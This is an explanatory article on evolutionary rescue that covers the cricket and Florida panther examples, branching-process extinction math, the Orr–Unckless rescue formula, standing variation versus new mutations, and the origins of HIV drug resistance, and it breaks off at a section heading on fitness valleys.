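# Evolutionary rescue: how small introduced populations and emerging pathogens adapt before they die out

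## What is evolutionary rescue, and why do small populations usually die out first?

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a declining population that would otherwise have died out recovers through inherited adaptation. The term covers both a wild species that adapts to polluted water and a bacterial infection that becomes resistant during a course of antibiotics. Conservation biologists generally hope for rescue, while doctors and farmers try to prevent it.

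The field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus* on the Hawaiian island of Kauai is a well-studied case. Males sing by rubbing their wings together, and the song attracts females. It also attracts *Ormia ochracea*, a parasitoid fly from North America whose young develop inside the cricket and kill it. The fly had lived alongside the crickets on Kauai for more than ten years when a protective variant, *flatwing*, appeared between 2001 and 2003, according to *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution*. The variant, which behaves as a change at a single place on the X chromosome, gives males wings like a female's. These wings make no sound, so the fly cannot find the males by ear. Silent males went from 0% to over 95% of all males in about 20 to 30 generations, and have since reached 100% on Kauai, according to *Rapid parallel adaptation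 despite gene flow in silent crickets*. (*Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* gives a lower figure of fewer than 20 generations, at three to four generations a year.) The variant spread even though males that cannot sing have lost their main signal for attracting females and facing down rivals.

Adaptation counts as evolutionary rescue only if three conditions hold. First, the population must be shrinking because its common, unadapted variant, the wild type, cannot replace itself in the present conditions. Second, the recovery must come from variants that offspring inherit, not from individuals adjusting their behavior or physiology within a lifetime. Third, the population must have been certain to disappear without those variants, which is the hardest condition to show. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, lists the crickets among animals that persisted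 after evolving resistance to a lethal newcomer, but claims only that infested populations may shrink far enough to be in danger of extinction. There is no comparable Kauai population without *flatwing* to show what would have happened otherwise. Most field cases share this weakness. Extinction depends partly on chance, so estimating its probability takes many replicate populations, and a rebound in the wild may mean only that the original stress has eased, as *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* points out.

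### Absolute and relative fitness

A variant can spread through a population without saving it, because its spread depends on relative fitness, while the population's survival depends on absolute fitness. Absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring per individual per generation (in a sexual species, each offspring counts as half for each parent). If it is below one, the population shrinks. Relative fitness is a variant's success compared with that of the other variants around it. Ecologists have traditionally worked with absolute fitness and evolutionary biologists with relative fitness, and Bell regards combining the two in a single framework as the basic innovation of this field.

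Natural selection depends on relative fitness, while extinction depends on absolute fitness. Suppose a population of 10,000 includes 100 carriers of a rare variant, and the wild type has an absolute fitness of 0.8. The table gives average numbers for two possible variants, with absolute fitnesses of 0.95 and 1.05. Percentages are the variant's share of the whole population.

| Generation | Wild type (0.8) | Variant at 0.95 | Variant at 1.05 |
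|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 10 | 1,063 | 60 (5%) | 163 (13%) |
| 23 | 58 | 31 (34%) | 307 (84%) |
| 40 | 1 | 13 (91%) | 704 (over 99%) |
| 95 | 0 | fewer than 1 | 10,303 (100%) |

The variant at 0.95 outcompetes the wild type. By generation 40 it makes up nine tenths of the population, but only 14 individuals remain and the population is still shrinking, so the variant has only delayed extinction. The variant at 1.05 is a rescue mutant, a variant that more than replaces itself in the conditions that make the wild type decline. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) sets the same requirement in its glossary, where a "resistant" variant must have a positive growth rate of its own, however badly the wild type is doing.

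Bell criticizes the medical account of resistance within a patient for relying only on relative fitness, whereas population biologists have consistently treated absolute growth as a condition of rescue. At a high enough dose of an antibiotic, neither the sensitive nor the resistant bacteria can grow, so it no longer matters which has the higher relative fitness.

Adding the last column to the wild type's gives the total population, which follows the U-shaped curve characteristic of a rescue. The total falls steeply at first because nearly everyone is wild type. It reaches a low of about 366 around generation 23 and then climbs, regaining 10,000 after about 94 generations, so the U is lopsided, with a long right arm. Rescue mutants are already in the majority by generation 17, but the total keeps falling for another six generations because the wild type loses more individuals than the mutants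 gain. During those generations, someone who counted only the total would think the population was heading for extinction.

### Chance loss

These are averages, but a rare variant can be lost by chance. A single rescue mutant may leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to its genes. The standard tool for calculating how often this happens is the branching process, a model in which each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. In the simplest version, the Galton–Watson process, every individual reproduces once and then dies.

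Let p₀ be the probability that an individual leaves no offspring, p₁ the probability that it leaves one, and so on, and let q be the probability that the lineage of a single founder eventually dies out. The lineage ends if the founder has no offspring, or has one whose own lineage ends, or has two whose lineages both end, and so forth:

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1, as *Extinction in a branching process* (2012) explains.

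A common assumption is that offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which arises when each of many possible offspring has a small, independent chance of surviving. With a mean of m offspring, the equation simplifies to q = e^(m(q − 1)). For m = 1.1, the solution is q ≈ 0.82, so a single founder's lineage has only about an 18% chance of surviving, even though each member more than replaces itself on average. Most of the losses come early. One founder in three leaves no offspring, and about 75% of lineages have ended by the tenth generation, with only about another 7% ending later.

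The chance that at least one lineage lasts rises quickly with the number of individuals, from 86% for ten such individuals to more than 99% for 25. Biologists use the term "establishment" for the growth of a lineage from a few individuals to enough that it is unlikely to be lost by chance.

With a mean of 0.9, the only solution is q = 1, so the lineage always ends, though it can last for a while. A process with a mean below one is called subcritical and goes extinct with probability 1, as *The effect of linkage on establishment and survival of locally beneficial mutations* (2013) states for its own model with Poisson offspring. A founder leaves on average 0.9 offspring, 0.81 grandoffspring, 0.73 great-grandoffspring and so on. The expected total, including the founder, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 individuals. Few lineages are close to that average. About 41% consist of the founder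 alone, and a few exceed a hundred individuals.

The 18% depends on the Poisson assumption as well as on the mean. If one individual in ten instead leaves 11 offspring and the other nine leave none, the mean is still 1.1, but a single founder's lineage survives only about 2% of the time.

This matters for infectious disease, where some patients infect many people and most infect few or none. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects in a population where everyone is susceptible. It is the pathogen's absolute fitness if we count infected people as the individuals and new infections as their offspring. At an R0 of 0.9, every outbreak ends on its own, after an average of ten cases including the first. At 1.1, an epidemic is possible, but most introductions will still die out.

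A beneficial mutation is more likely to be lost by chance in a shrinking population. If the wild type declines at a rate r per generation, its absolute fitness is 1 − r. A mutant with a fitness advantage s over the wild type has an absolute fitness of roughly 1 + s − r, and its chance of establishment is about 2(s − r) when s and r are both small. Orr and Unckless (2008) take this result from branching-process theory in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*. In a population of stable size the chance would be about 2s, an approximation that goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927. A mutant with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of establishment in a stable population, 4% in one that shrinks by 1% per generation, and 2% in one that shrinks by 2%.

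### Why size matters so much

In Bell's account, large populations have an advantage because they hold more variants when conditions change and produce more new mutations afterwards. They also last longer and so have more time to adapt, but this adds little to their advantage. With an absolute fitness of 0.9, a population of 100 takes about 44 generations on average to shrink to a single individual, and a population a hundred times larger takes only twice as long, about 87 generations.

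If a declining population produces ten individuals per founder before it dies out, a small population of 100 founders produces about 1,000 individuals and a large one of 10,000 founders produces about 100,000. If one individual in a million is a rescue mutant, the small population has a 0.1% chance of ever containing one, and the large population has about a 10% chance. The chance of rescue is lower still, because a mutant can be lost by chance before it spreads. On these numbers, both populations will probably die out, and the small one almost certainly will. Orr and Unckless combine the supply of mutants with their chance of establishment in a single formula for rescue.

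The branching process treats individuals as independent, so it leaves out another handicap of small populations. In many species, individuals need each other to find mates or defend against predators. This can cause an Allee effect, named for the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, in which growth per individual falls at low numbers. If the effect is strong, a population below a certain threshold declines even if it would grow at higher numbers. If the rescued population in the table had started at a tenth of the size, with 1,000 individuals and ten mutants, its low point would have been about 37 instead of 366. With a threshold of 50, the larger population would recover and the smaller one would not, although both have the same genetic makeup.

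Low numbers can also help a population recover if crowding had been limiting its growth, because the survivors have more food and space. Bell expects such a population to recover more readily than one whose growth rate is the same at every density. Which effect is stronger depends on the species.

### Demographic and genetic rescue

*Evolutionary rescue in a changing world* (Carlson, Cunningham and Westley, 2014) distinguishes evolutionary rescue from two other processes that can save a shrinking population and have confusingly similar names.

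Demographic rescue occurs when immigrants arrive fast enough to make up for a population's losses. A population with an absolute fitness of 0.9 that receives ten immigrants per generation will settle at about 100 individuals and can stay there indefinitely. The population has not adapted, so it will decline again if immigration stops.

Genetic rescue, in the narrow sense, is relief from inbreeding. When close relatives in a small, isolated population mate, their offspring inherit harmful gene variants from both parents, and fitness drops. A few unrelated immigrants can reverse this, much more through the genes they bring than through their added numbers. The Florida panther is the best-known example. In *Genetic rescue to the rescue*, Whiteley, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) recount that managers moved eight panthers from Texas into a highly inbred population of about 22, which then tripled,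 going from shrinking by 5% a year to growing by 4% a year. They consider it a success but concede that a single population without a control cannot settle the cause, since good years for panthers might have produced some of the growth.

Whiteley and colleagues prefer a wider definition of genetic rescue, which includes any increase in population growth from newly arrived gene variants, beyond what the immigrants add by their numbers alone. This definition overlaps with evolutionary rescue, because immigrants may carry a variant that lets a population cope with a changed environment. But evolutionary rescue is adaptation to conditions that have become too harsh for the wild type, whereas genetic rescue can also help a population that is failing because of inbreeding in an environment that has not changed.

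### A short history of the idea

For most of the twentieth century, models of adaptation held population size fixed, so the population survived whether a beneficial mutation spread or disappeared. Orr and Unckless credit the British biologist John Maynard Smith with describing adaptation in 1989 as a race against extinction.

In *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995), published in the journal *Evolution*, Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt mathematically compared the time a population takes to fall to a dangerously low density with the time selection takes to restore its growth. They also described the U-shaped curve that population size follows during rescue. Two years later they used branching processes to account for chance, and in 2008 Orr and Unckless extended that approach to compare rescue by new mutations with rescue by variants already present.

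Medical researchers had meanwhile been studying much the same problem under the name of drug resistance, with influential models dating back at least to a 1979 paper by Goldie and Coldman. When Alexander and colleagues mapped the later work that cited eight influential theoretical papers from each field, they found few links between the two. Three years later, Bell still described the fields as "quite isolated from one another".

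## How likely is one mutation to save a declining population?

In the simplest kind of rescue, a single mutation turns decline into growth. Orr and Unckless showed in 2008 that the probability of such a rescue depends on four quantities: the starting population size (N₀), the fraction by which the wild type shrinks each generation (r), the mutant's fitness advantage over the wild type (s), and the rate of rescue mutations per individual per generation (u).

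In the model, the environment changes suddenly and then stays the same. No rescue mutants exist at the start, so the population depends entirely on new mutations. The organisms are haploid (each carries one copy of every gene), as bacteria are.

### Deriving the formula

The first step is to count the mutants that the population produces before it disappears. The wild type numbers N₀ at the start, N₀(1 − r) after one generation, N₀(1 − r)² after two, and so on. A fraction u of each generation mutates, so the expected total is

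N₀u[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = N₀u/r

If a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1% per generation, a million individuals will live before the wild type is gone. With a mutation rate of one in a million, they produce one rescue mutant on average.

The second step is to find the chance that a mutant establishes. Let P be the chance that a single founder's lineage lasts, and m the average number of offspring. For Poisson offspring numbers, the extinction equation becomes 1 − P = e^(−mP). Taking logarithms and expanding gives

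m − 1 = P/2 + P²/3 + P³/4 + …

When P is small, the first term on the right is much larger than the others, so P ≈ 2(m − 1). In a population of stable size, m is 1 + s, so P ≈ 2s, which is Haldane's result. *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size* (Otto and Whitlock, 1997) extended the calculation to growing and shrinking populations. In a steadily shrinking population, m is (1 − r)(1 + s), or roughly 1 + s − r, so P ≈ 2(s − r).

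Multiplying the two results gives the expected number of mutants that establish, 2N₀u(s − r)/r. This is not yet a probability, since it can exceed one. The population dies out only if no mutant establishes. Because mutations are rare and independent, the number that establish follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of zero is e raised to minus the mean. The chance of rescue is therefore

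P(rescue) ≈ 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]

Orr and Unckless compared the formula with computer simulations in which the number of offspring varied by chance in both the wild type and the mutants. The formula agreed well with the simulations as long as s was not too large.

Suppose r = 0.01, s = 0.02 and u is one in a million. A population of 10,000 produces one mutant on average, which has a 2% chance of establishing, so the chance of rescue is about 2%. A population of a million produces about 100 mutants, of which two establish on average, and the chance of rescue is 86%. A population needs about 350,000 individuals for an even chance of rescue and 1.5 million for a 95% chance.

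The table gives the chance of rescue for several starting sizes, all with a mutation rate of one in a million.

| Starting size | r = 0.01, s = 0.02 | r = 0.01, s = 0.03 | r = 0.02, s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | 98% | 63% |

Rescue becomes less likely as a population shrinks, because fewer mutants arise in each generation. With r = 0.01, half of all rescuing mutations arise in the first 69 generations, and 95% in the first 300. By contrast, a population that stayed at 10,000 would eventually adapt, because a mutant with a 2% advantage would arise and establish about once every 2,500 generations.

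### How each quantity affects the odds

The formula multiplies starting size by mutation rate, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. While rescue is unlikely, its chance is nearly proportional to each. The chance levels off once the expected number of successful mutants reaches several. Alexander and colleagues list starting size among the factors that affect rescue in laboratory experiments.

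The chance of rescue depends on the number of copies of the rescue variant, not its share of the population. Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, describe the exponent as the number of copies multiplied by the chance that each one establishes. In a diploid species, each individual carries two copies of every gene, which doubles the opportunities for mutation, so 2N₀ replaces N₀. In that case, s is the advantage of an individual with one mutant copy, because almost no individual has two while the mutation is rare.

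A higher mutation rate has drawbacks that the formula leaves out, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, Tuffaha and Wahl (2025) modeled mutators, which are lineages with an unusually high mutation rate. Researchers have found *Escherichia coli* mutators with rates up to 1,000 times those of typical laboratory strains. In the model, a lineage's growth falls in proportion to its overall mutation rate and stops at a critical rate. Mutators could raise the chance of rescue substantially, but strong ones helped most when the wild type had a low mutation rate. If the wild type's rate was already high, an increase brought less benefit and more harm.

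A faster decline reduces both the number of mutants and the chance that each one establishes. With s = 0.03, doubling r from 0.01 to 0.02 halves both, so the chance of rescue for a population of 10,000 falls from 3.9% to 1.0%. With s = 0.02, the same doubling makes rescue impossible, because the mutant then only replaces itself and doesn't increase.

These comparisons hold the mutant's relative advantage fixed, so whatever harms the wild type also harms the mutant. A fully resistant bacterium might instead grow equally well at any dose of an antibiotic. A higher dose would then increase r and s together and leave s − r unchanged. The first and third columns of the table show this case, because the mutant's absolute fitness is about 1.01 in both. Doubling r from 0.01 to 0.02 only halves the supply of mutants, so the chance of rescue for 10,000 individuals falls from 2% to 1%.

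### How far a rescued population falls

Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, calculated the average size over time of the populations that survive. If a population starts with a few copies of the rescue variant, its expected size after t generations, given that it is rescued, is

N(t) ≈ N₀e^(−rt) + e^((s−r)t)/[2(s − r)]

The first term is the shrinking number of wild-type individuals, and the second is the growing number of mutants. The numerator of the second fraction, e^((s−r)t), is the average number of descendants of a single mutant. The denominator is the probability that a single mutant establishes. Dividing by it corrects for counting only populations with a successful mutant.

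If 100 populations each start with one mutant and s − r = 0.01, about 98 lose the mutant lineage and two keep it. After 265 generations, the 100 populations average about 14 mutants, or 1,400 in total. Nearly all of these are in the two populations that kept the lineage, so those two have about 700 each.

The successful mutants are no fitter than the ones that disappeared. By chance, they left more offspring than expected in their first few generations and so got past the stage at which most lineages end. Looking only at rescued populations selects these lucky lineages, which grow as if they had started with 50 copies instead of one. John Maynard Smith described this effect in 1971 for populations of stable size. The correction applies only after the early losses, since at t = 0 the formula would give 50 mutants instead of one.

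The formula does not include the number of copies of the mutation present at the start. If there are only a few, usually just one leaves a lasting lineage. Extra copies make rescue more likely but barely change the average size of rescued populations.

The average population is smallest after ln(2N₀r)/s generations, when its size is

N(min) ≈ [N₀s/(s − r)] × (2N₀r)^(−r/s)

For N₀ = 10,000, r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the population reaches its low point of about 1,400 individuals after about 265 generations, when half are wild type and half are mutant. It regains its original size after about 530 generations. Without the correction for luck, the same calculation for a single starting copy would put the low point at 200 individuals, after about 460 generations. Orr and Unckless found that only the corrected curve closely matched their simulations. At the low point, the simulated populations had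 0.92 mutants for every wild-type individual, compared with a predicted ratio of one.

If rescue depends on a new mutation, the population keeps shrinking before a successful mutant arises. This delay multiplies the second term of the curve by r/s, which is one half in this example. The population's low point comes later, at about 300 generations, and is deeper, at about 1,000 individuals. Populations saved by a new mutation are therefore likely to lose more of their genetic diversity.

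A population that declines faster also falls to a lower minimum size. For a population of 10,000 that starts with a few mutants and has s = 0.03, doubling r from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers that minimum from about 2,600 individuals to about 550. Fewer populations therefore survive a harsher change, and those that do shrink further, which leaves them more exposed to an Allee effect.

The number of mutants in a rescued population can differ greatly from the average. It roughly follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. In the main example, the average at generation 265 is about 700 mutants, but one rescued population in ten has fewer than about 75 and one in ten has more than about 1,600. A population with very few mutants at that point may still recover.

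### When the assumptions fail

Orr and Unckless treat rescue as a change at one locus, a single place in the genome. They consider this realistic for many sudden changes caused by humans, such as a new insecticide. Resistance to the insecticide cyclodiene seems to involve very few genes, perhaps one. If a mutation in any one of several genes would be enough, the formula still works with u as the combined mutation rate. Ten such genes would raise the chance of rescue from 2% to about 18% in the example with 10,000 individuals. If survival requires several mutations together, the formula greatly overestimates the chance of rescue, because a single mutant cannot save the population. When many genes each have a small effect, the outcome also depends on how much genetic variation there is and how it is distributed among those genes, as *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community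 persistence* notes.

The environment may also change gradually. Both r and s then vary over time, so a mutant's chance of surviving depends on when it arises. In Tuffaha and Wahl's model, the rescue variant grows poorly at first and better as conditions worsen for the wild type. A mutant that appears too early can die out before its advantage takes effect, but a slower decline gives the population more time to produce mutants.

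Some populations crash once and then hold steady instead of shrinking every generation. Otto and Whitlock calculated that if a population halves in a single generation, a beneficial mutation that arose just before the crash has about half its usual chance of becoming established. A mutation that arose many generations earlier is hardly affected unless its advantage is weak, because by the time of the crash it has usually disappeared or become common enough that it is unlikely to be lost.

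The formula also leaves out competition. In the example with a million individuals, about 70% of rescued populations have more than one successful mutant lineage. These lineages may eventually compete for space, but the population survives whichever of them wins. Competition with the wild type is a more serious problem, because it can stop a mutant from establishing. Orr and Unckless simulated populations in which the mutant's growth slowed as total numbers approached the carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can support. Rescue was less likely than the formula predicts, because most mutants arise early, when the population is still large and crowding holds them back the most.

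For mutants with a large advantage, 2(s − r) overstates the chance of establishment. The error is small for a 5% advantage in a population that shrinks by 1% per generation, where the approximation gives 8% and Otto and Whitlock give an exact value of 7.5%. But for a mutant that leaves 1.5 offspring on average, the approximation gives 100%, while the exact figure for Poisson offspring is about 58%. The formula Orr and Unckless suggest for such mutants, 1 − exp[−2(s − r)], gives 63%. Tanaka and Wahl avoid the approximation by solving the extinction equation numerically.

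The factor of 2 depends on the Poisson assumption. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* derives a formula of the same form for organisms that reproduce repeatedly until they die at a random time. Their offspring numbers vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, so a mutant's chance of establishment is only about s − r. In the example with 10,000 individuals, this halves the chance of rescue to about 1%.

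Population geneticists often account for such variation through the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random genetic change. For a large population of stable size, *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result for a mutant's chance of establishment as 2s × Nₑ/N, where N is the actual number of individuals. Nₑ is almost always smaller than N, so real mutants usually have a lower chance of establishment than Haldane's 2s. If the same holds in shrinking populations, the rescue formula will tend to overestimate their chance of rescue.

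## Does rescue come from variants already present or from new mutations?

Many populations hold a few rescue mutants in their standing genetic variation, the variants present when conditions change. Orr and Unckless (2014) compared this source with new mutation by counting copies of the rescue variant.

### Counting the copies

If a fraction p₀ of the population carries the variant at the start, there are N₀p₀ copies. New mutation adds an average of N₀u/r more before the wild type disappears. Old or new, each copy has about the same chance of establishment, 2(s − r), so the source that supplies more copies is more likely to save the population. Standing variation is the likelier source when N₀p₀ exceeds N₀u/r, or

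p₀ > u/r

Orr and Unckless simulated a population of 10,000 with a rate of decline (r) of 0.00333 and a mutation rate (u) of one in a million. The threshold frequency, u/r, is then 0.0003, or three individuals in 10,000. Three existing copies therefore equal the number of new mutants the population is expected to produce during its whole decline. The simulations agreed closely with this threshold.

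Starting size and the mutant's advantage cancel out of the condition because they affect both sources equally. The rate of decline matters because a faster decline leaves fewer wild-type parents to produce new mutants. If the same population shrank ten times as fast, it would produce only 0.3 new mutants on average, and a single existing copy would contribute more to the chance of rescue.

The chance of rescue from either source depends on the total number of copies:

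P(rescue) ≈ 1 − exp[−2N₀(s − r)(p₀ + u/r)]

In the example with s = 0.01, the chance of rescue is 3.9% from three existing copies alone and the same from new mutations alone. With both sources, the chance is 7.7%, slightly less than the sum because both would succeed in a few populations. *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment* expresses the total equivalently, as the chance of rescue from standing variation plus the chance that standing variation fails and a new mutation succeeds.

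The condition holds whatever the variant's history, including one that the population gained by interbreeding. Often, though, a variant that helps in the new environment was slightly harmful in the old one. Suppose it lowered fitness by a fraction s_d. Each generation, mutation raised its frequency by about u and selection lowered it by about s_dp₀. The frequency stops changing when the two are equal, at p₀ = u/s_d, which geneticists call mutation–selection balance. Substituting this into the condition gives u/s_d > u/r, or

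s_d < r

Standing variation is then the more likely source of rescue if the variant's earlier fitness disadvantage was smaller than the wild type's current rate of decline. The mutation rate doesn't affect this comparison because mutation produces both the existing copies and the new ones. In the example, an earlier disadvantage of 0.1% leaves an average of ten copies already in the population, compared with three from new mutation. With a disadvantage of 1%, the average number of existing copies falls to one.

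A severe change makes r large, so rescue should usually come from standing variation unless the variant greatly reduced fitness in the old environment. Alexander and colleagues found that theorists in conservation and medicine had independently reached similar conclusions. They also noted a weakness in the models, which typically set a variant's fitness in the new environment independently of its fitness in the old one. If the variants best suited to the new conditions were also the least fit in the old ones, they would be rarer at the start than they are in the models.

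### Why a larger population can be at greater risk

Mutation–selection balance gives a variant's average frequency, but the actual frequency in a small population can be very different. Genetic drift, the random change in a variant's frequency from one generation to the next, can overcome weak selection and make a slightly harmful variant common. Tanaka and Wahl accounted for drift and found that larger populations are not always more likely to survive.

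In their main example, the variant costs 0.1% before the change. Afterwards the wild type shrinks by 1% per generation and the variant grows by 4%. Mutations to and from the variant each occur at a rate of one in 100,000. Their formula gives these chances of survival:

| Population size | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 | over 99% |

Drift outweighs selection in populations smaller than about 1/s_d, here 1,000. In more than four out of ten populations of 100, the variant has replaced the wild type by chance, and almost all of these populations survive. In populations of 1,000, selection has limited such takeovers to about one in ten, and the other populations usually have too few copies of the variant for rescue to be reliable. A population of 10,000 has about 100 copies on average, and in a population of 100,000 a new copy arises every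 generation.

A population in which every individual already carries the variant does not need rescue. When Tanaka and Wahl excluded such populations, the chance of survival rose steadily with population size, so their result concerns survival in general, not evolutionary rescue. The dip also disappears if the variant was previously so slightly harmful that drift governs its frequency at every size considered, or so harmful that selection keeps it rare even in tiny populations. The dip is shallower if mutations that destroy the variant are more common than those that create it.

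The calculation also assumes that the population has reached a long-run balance between mutation, selection and drift, which takes roughly 1/u generations, or 100,000 in this example. Tanaka and Wahl doubt that populations of a few hundred would last that long, because harmful mutations build up in them. They suggest that several small populations might survive a sudden change better than one large one, but the same buildup would lower the small populations' chances.

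### How researchers tell the sources apart

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die, then often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) used a method now known as the fluctuation test to investigate whether contact with the virus makes a few cells resistant or whether those cells were already resistant.

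They spread *E. coli* on plates covered with a virus that kills it and counted the colonies that grew. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes how some samples came from a single culture and others from many cultures grown separately. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the counts in both sets of samples would follow a Poisson distribution, with a variance equal to the mean.

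If mutations instead arise during the earlier growth, the number of resistant cells depends on when they occur. A mutation ten divisions before plating leaves about 1,000 resistant descendants, while one in the last division leaves a single cell. A few cultures should therefore be "jackpots" with huge numbers of resistant cells, but samples from the same culture should give similar counts because they share the same history. Luria and Delbrück found far more variation between cultures than between samples of one culture, so the mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

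Biologists still use the test when they suspect that stress causes the mutations. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* applied it to bacteria that regain the ability to grow on a restricted food source, which some had attributed to starvation. The counts varied widely between cultures. This variation and the results of two other methods suggest that the mutations arose before the starvation.

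However, the test can give a misleading estimate of the mutation rate. *Phenotypic delay in the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance* considers mutants that remain sensitive to a drug until cell division has diluted their old proteins. The most recent mutants die on the plate and are not counted, which distorts the distribution. Bacteria also have several other defenses against viruses, and Greenspan and Kukan (2024) suggest in *Historical Highlight* that Luria and Delbrück might have got results that were harder to interpret if they had used a different strain.

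A fluctuation test needs many replicate cultures, which neither a wild population nor a patient can provide. Researchers can instead sequence genes before and after the stress and look for the variant in the earlier sample. But a variant carried by one individual in 1,000 will be missing from about nine in ten samples of 100. Even if the variant is found beforehand, its lineage may die out and the same mutation may arise again, so rescue could still come from a new mutation. *Presence, persistence and effects of pre-treatment HIV-1 drug resistance variants* describes a patient in Kenya who had a resistance mutation on entering care but not after treatment began, apparently because the wild type had displaced it before the first dose.

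Another approach is to count how many times the adaptation arose. Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley (2014), in *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV*, studied 30 patients whose virus became resistant during drug treatment. In 17 of them, the only resistance mutation to take over was K103N, which swaps one amino acid in an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Two different genetic changes produce this swap. Seven of the 17 patients had both versions, so the adaptation must have arisen at least twice, a pattern called a soft selective sweep. The other ten had only one version, and their viruses had also lost much more genetic diversity. Some of these were probably hard sweeps, in which the descendants of a single mutant take over.

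Simulations by Pennings and colleagues showed that the expected number of origins is the same for old and new mutations, so several origins are not a sign of standing variation. The number depends on how often the mutation arises. If it appears more than once per generation, several lineages usually spread together. Timing was more informative in these patients. Some takeovers happened within a month or two of the start of treatment, which makes an existing variant the likely source. The number of origins can also change as a sweep proceeds, and *Drug Resistance Evolution in HIV in the Late 1990s* (Williams and Pennings 2020) describes both "softening" and "hardening" sweeps.

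### How much HIV drug resistance was there before treatment?

Pennings (2012), in *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, used the timing of resistance to estimate how often it came from variants present before treatment. In one group of patients starting three-drug therapy, doctors detected resistance in 9.5% during the first year, then in 3.7% of the remaining resistance-free patients per year during the second and third years. New mutations should arise at a roughly constant rate, so Pennings attributed the first-year excess of about 6% to pre-existing variants.

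On these figures, standing variation accounts for about 60% of the resistance that appears in the first year. New mutations have contributed as much as standing variation after about a year and a half, and after three years standing variation accounts for only about a third of the total. The 6% may be slightly too low, because a new mutant takes time to become common enough to detect. If that takes three months, fewer of the first year's cases come from new mutations, and the estimate rises to about 7%.

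The copy-counting argument can reproduce the estimate. Pennings assumed a combined mutation rate of 5 in 100,000 and that resistance reduced fitness by 5% before treatment, which gives an average resistance frequency of one in 1,000. With an effective population size of 2,000, a patient has two resistant copies on average. During treatment each copy leaves 1.017 offspring on average and so has about a 3.4% chance of establishing. Two copies give a chance of just under 7%, and variation between patients lowers this to about 6%. The agreement is not independent evidence, because Pennings chose the effective population size and the number of offspring per copy during treatment to fit the clinical data.

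In the same model, the drugs halve the wild-type population every generation. This rate of decline is far greater than the 5% fitness disadvantage that resistant virus had before treatment, so existing resistant copies should outnumber new ones by ten to one if the virus were going extinct. New copies can become as numerous as existing ones only because HIV persists, as long-lived infected cells keep releasing virus and some virus may also continue to replicate during treatment.

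A single dose of the drug nevirapine, given to women in labor to protect their babies from infection, provides a cleaner test. The drug lasts for only a few viral generations, which leaves little time for new mutations, so almost all the resistance that follows should come from existing variants. Pennings combined published studies and found detectable resistance six to eight weeks later in 39% of 952 women. Among 372 women who also received two other drugs during and after labor, the figure was 7.8%, close to the estimate for standard therapy. She estimates that a resistant virus leaves about 1.5 offspring on average when nevirapine is the only drug, so nearly any existing copy has a good chance of establishing, but the other drugs sharply reduce that chance.

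Trials in which patients stopped and restarted treatment gave a similar result. The risk of resistance increased with the length of the interruption and leveled off at about 6% per interruption at around 37 days. By then the virus has returned to its original numbers and has had time to rebuild its stock of resistant variants.

Later work has revised the model's assumptions more than the 6%. Pennings's 2012 values imply that a resistance mutation of any kind arises about once every ten generations in an untreated patient. The 2014 study by Pennings and colleagues concluded that K103N alone arises roughly once per generation, and Rouzine, Coffin and Weinberger (2014), in *Fifteen Years Later*, also argued for a large viral population. If the higher rate applies before treatment, patients start with more resistant copies, and each must have a smaller chance of establishment to produce the same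 6%. By contrast, *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* did not detect most of the resistance mutations it looked for in its ten patients, which suggests that many reduce the virus's fitness by more than 5% and are rarer before treatment.

The estimate is also specific to a particular period of treatment. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, analyzed viral sequences from 6,717 patients treated between 1989 and 2013. With older combinations from a single class of drugs, each resistance mutation was associated with a loss of about 4% of the virus's genetic diversity. With more effective combinations that included a second class, the loss was about 14%, as expected if resistance more often came from a single mutant. Their *Correction* (2017) fixed errors in 140 of the sequences and reported that the conclusions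 still held. Better drugs may have stopped existing variants from establishing, reduced the supply of new ones, or made several mutations necessary for resistance, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

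## What happens when survival needs several mutations?

Some adaptations require two or more mutations that are useless on their own. A new signal between cells, for example, may need changes in both the molecule that carries it and the receptor that detects it. If the intermediate variants are no fitter than the original, biologists say that the population must cross a fitness valley. The theory is simplest for a population of stable size, where the right combination has time to arise.

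### Crossing a valley in a stable population

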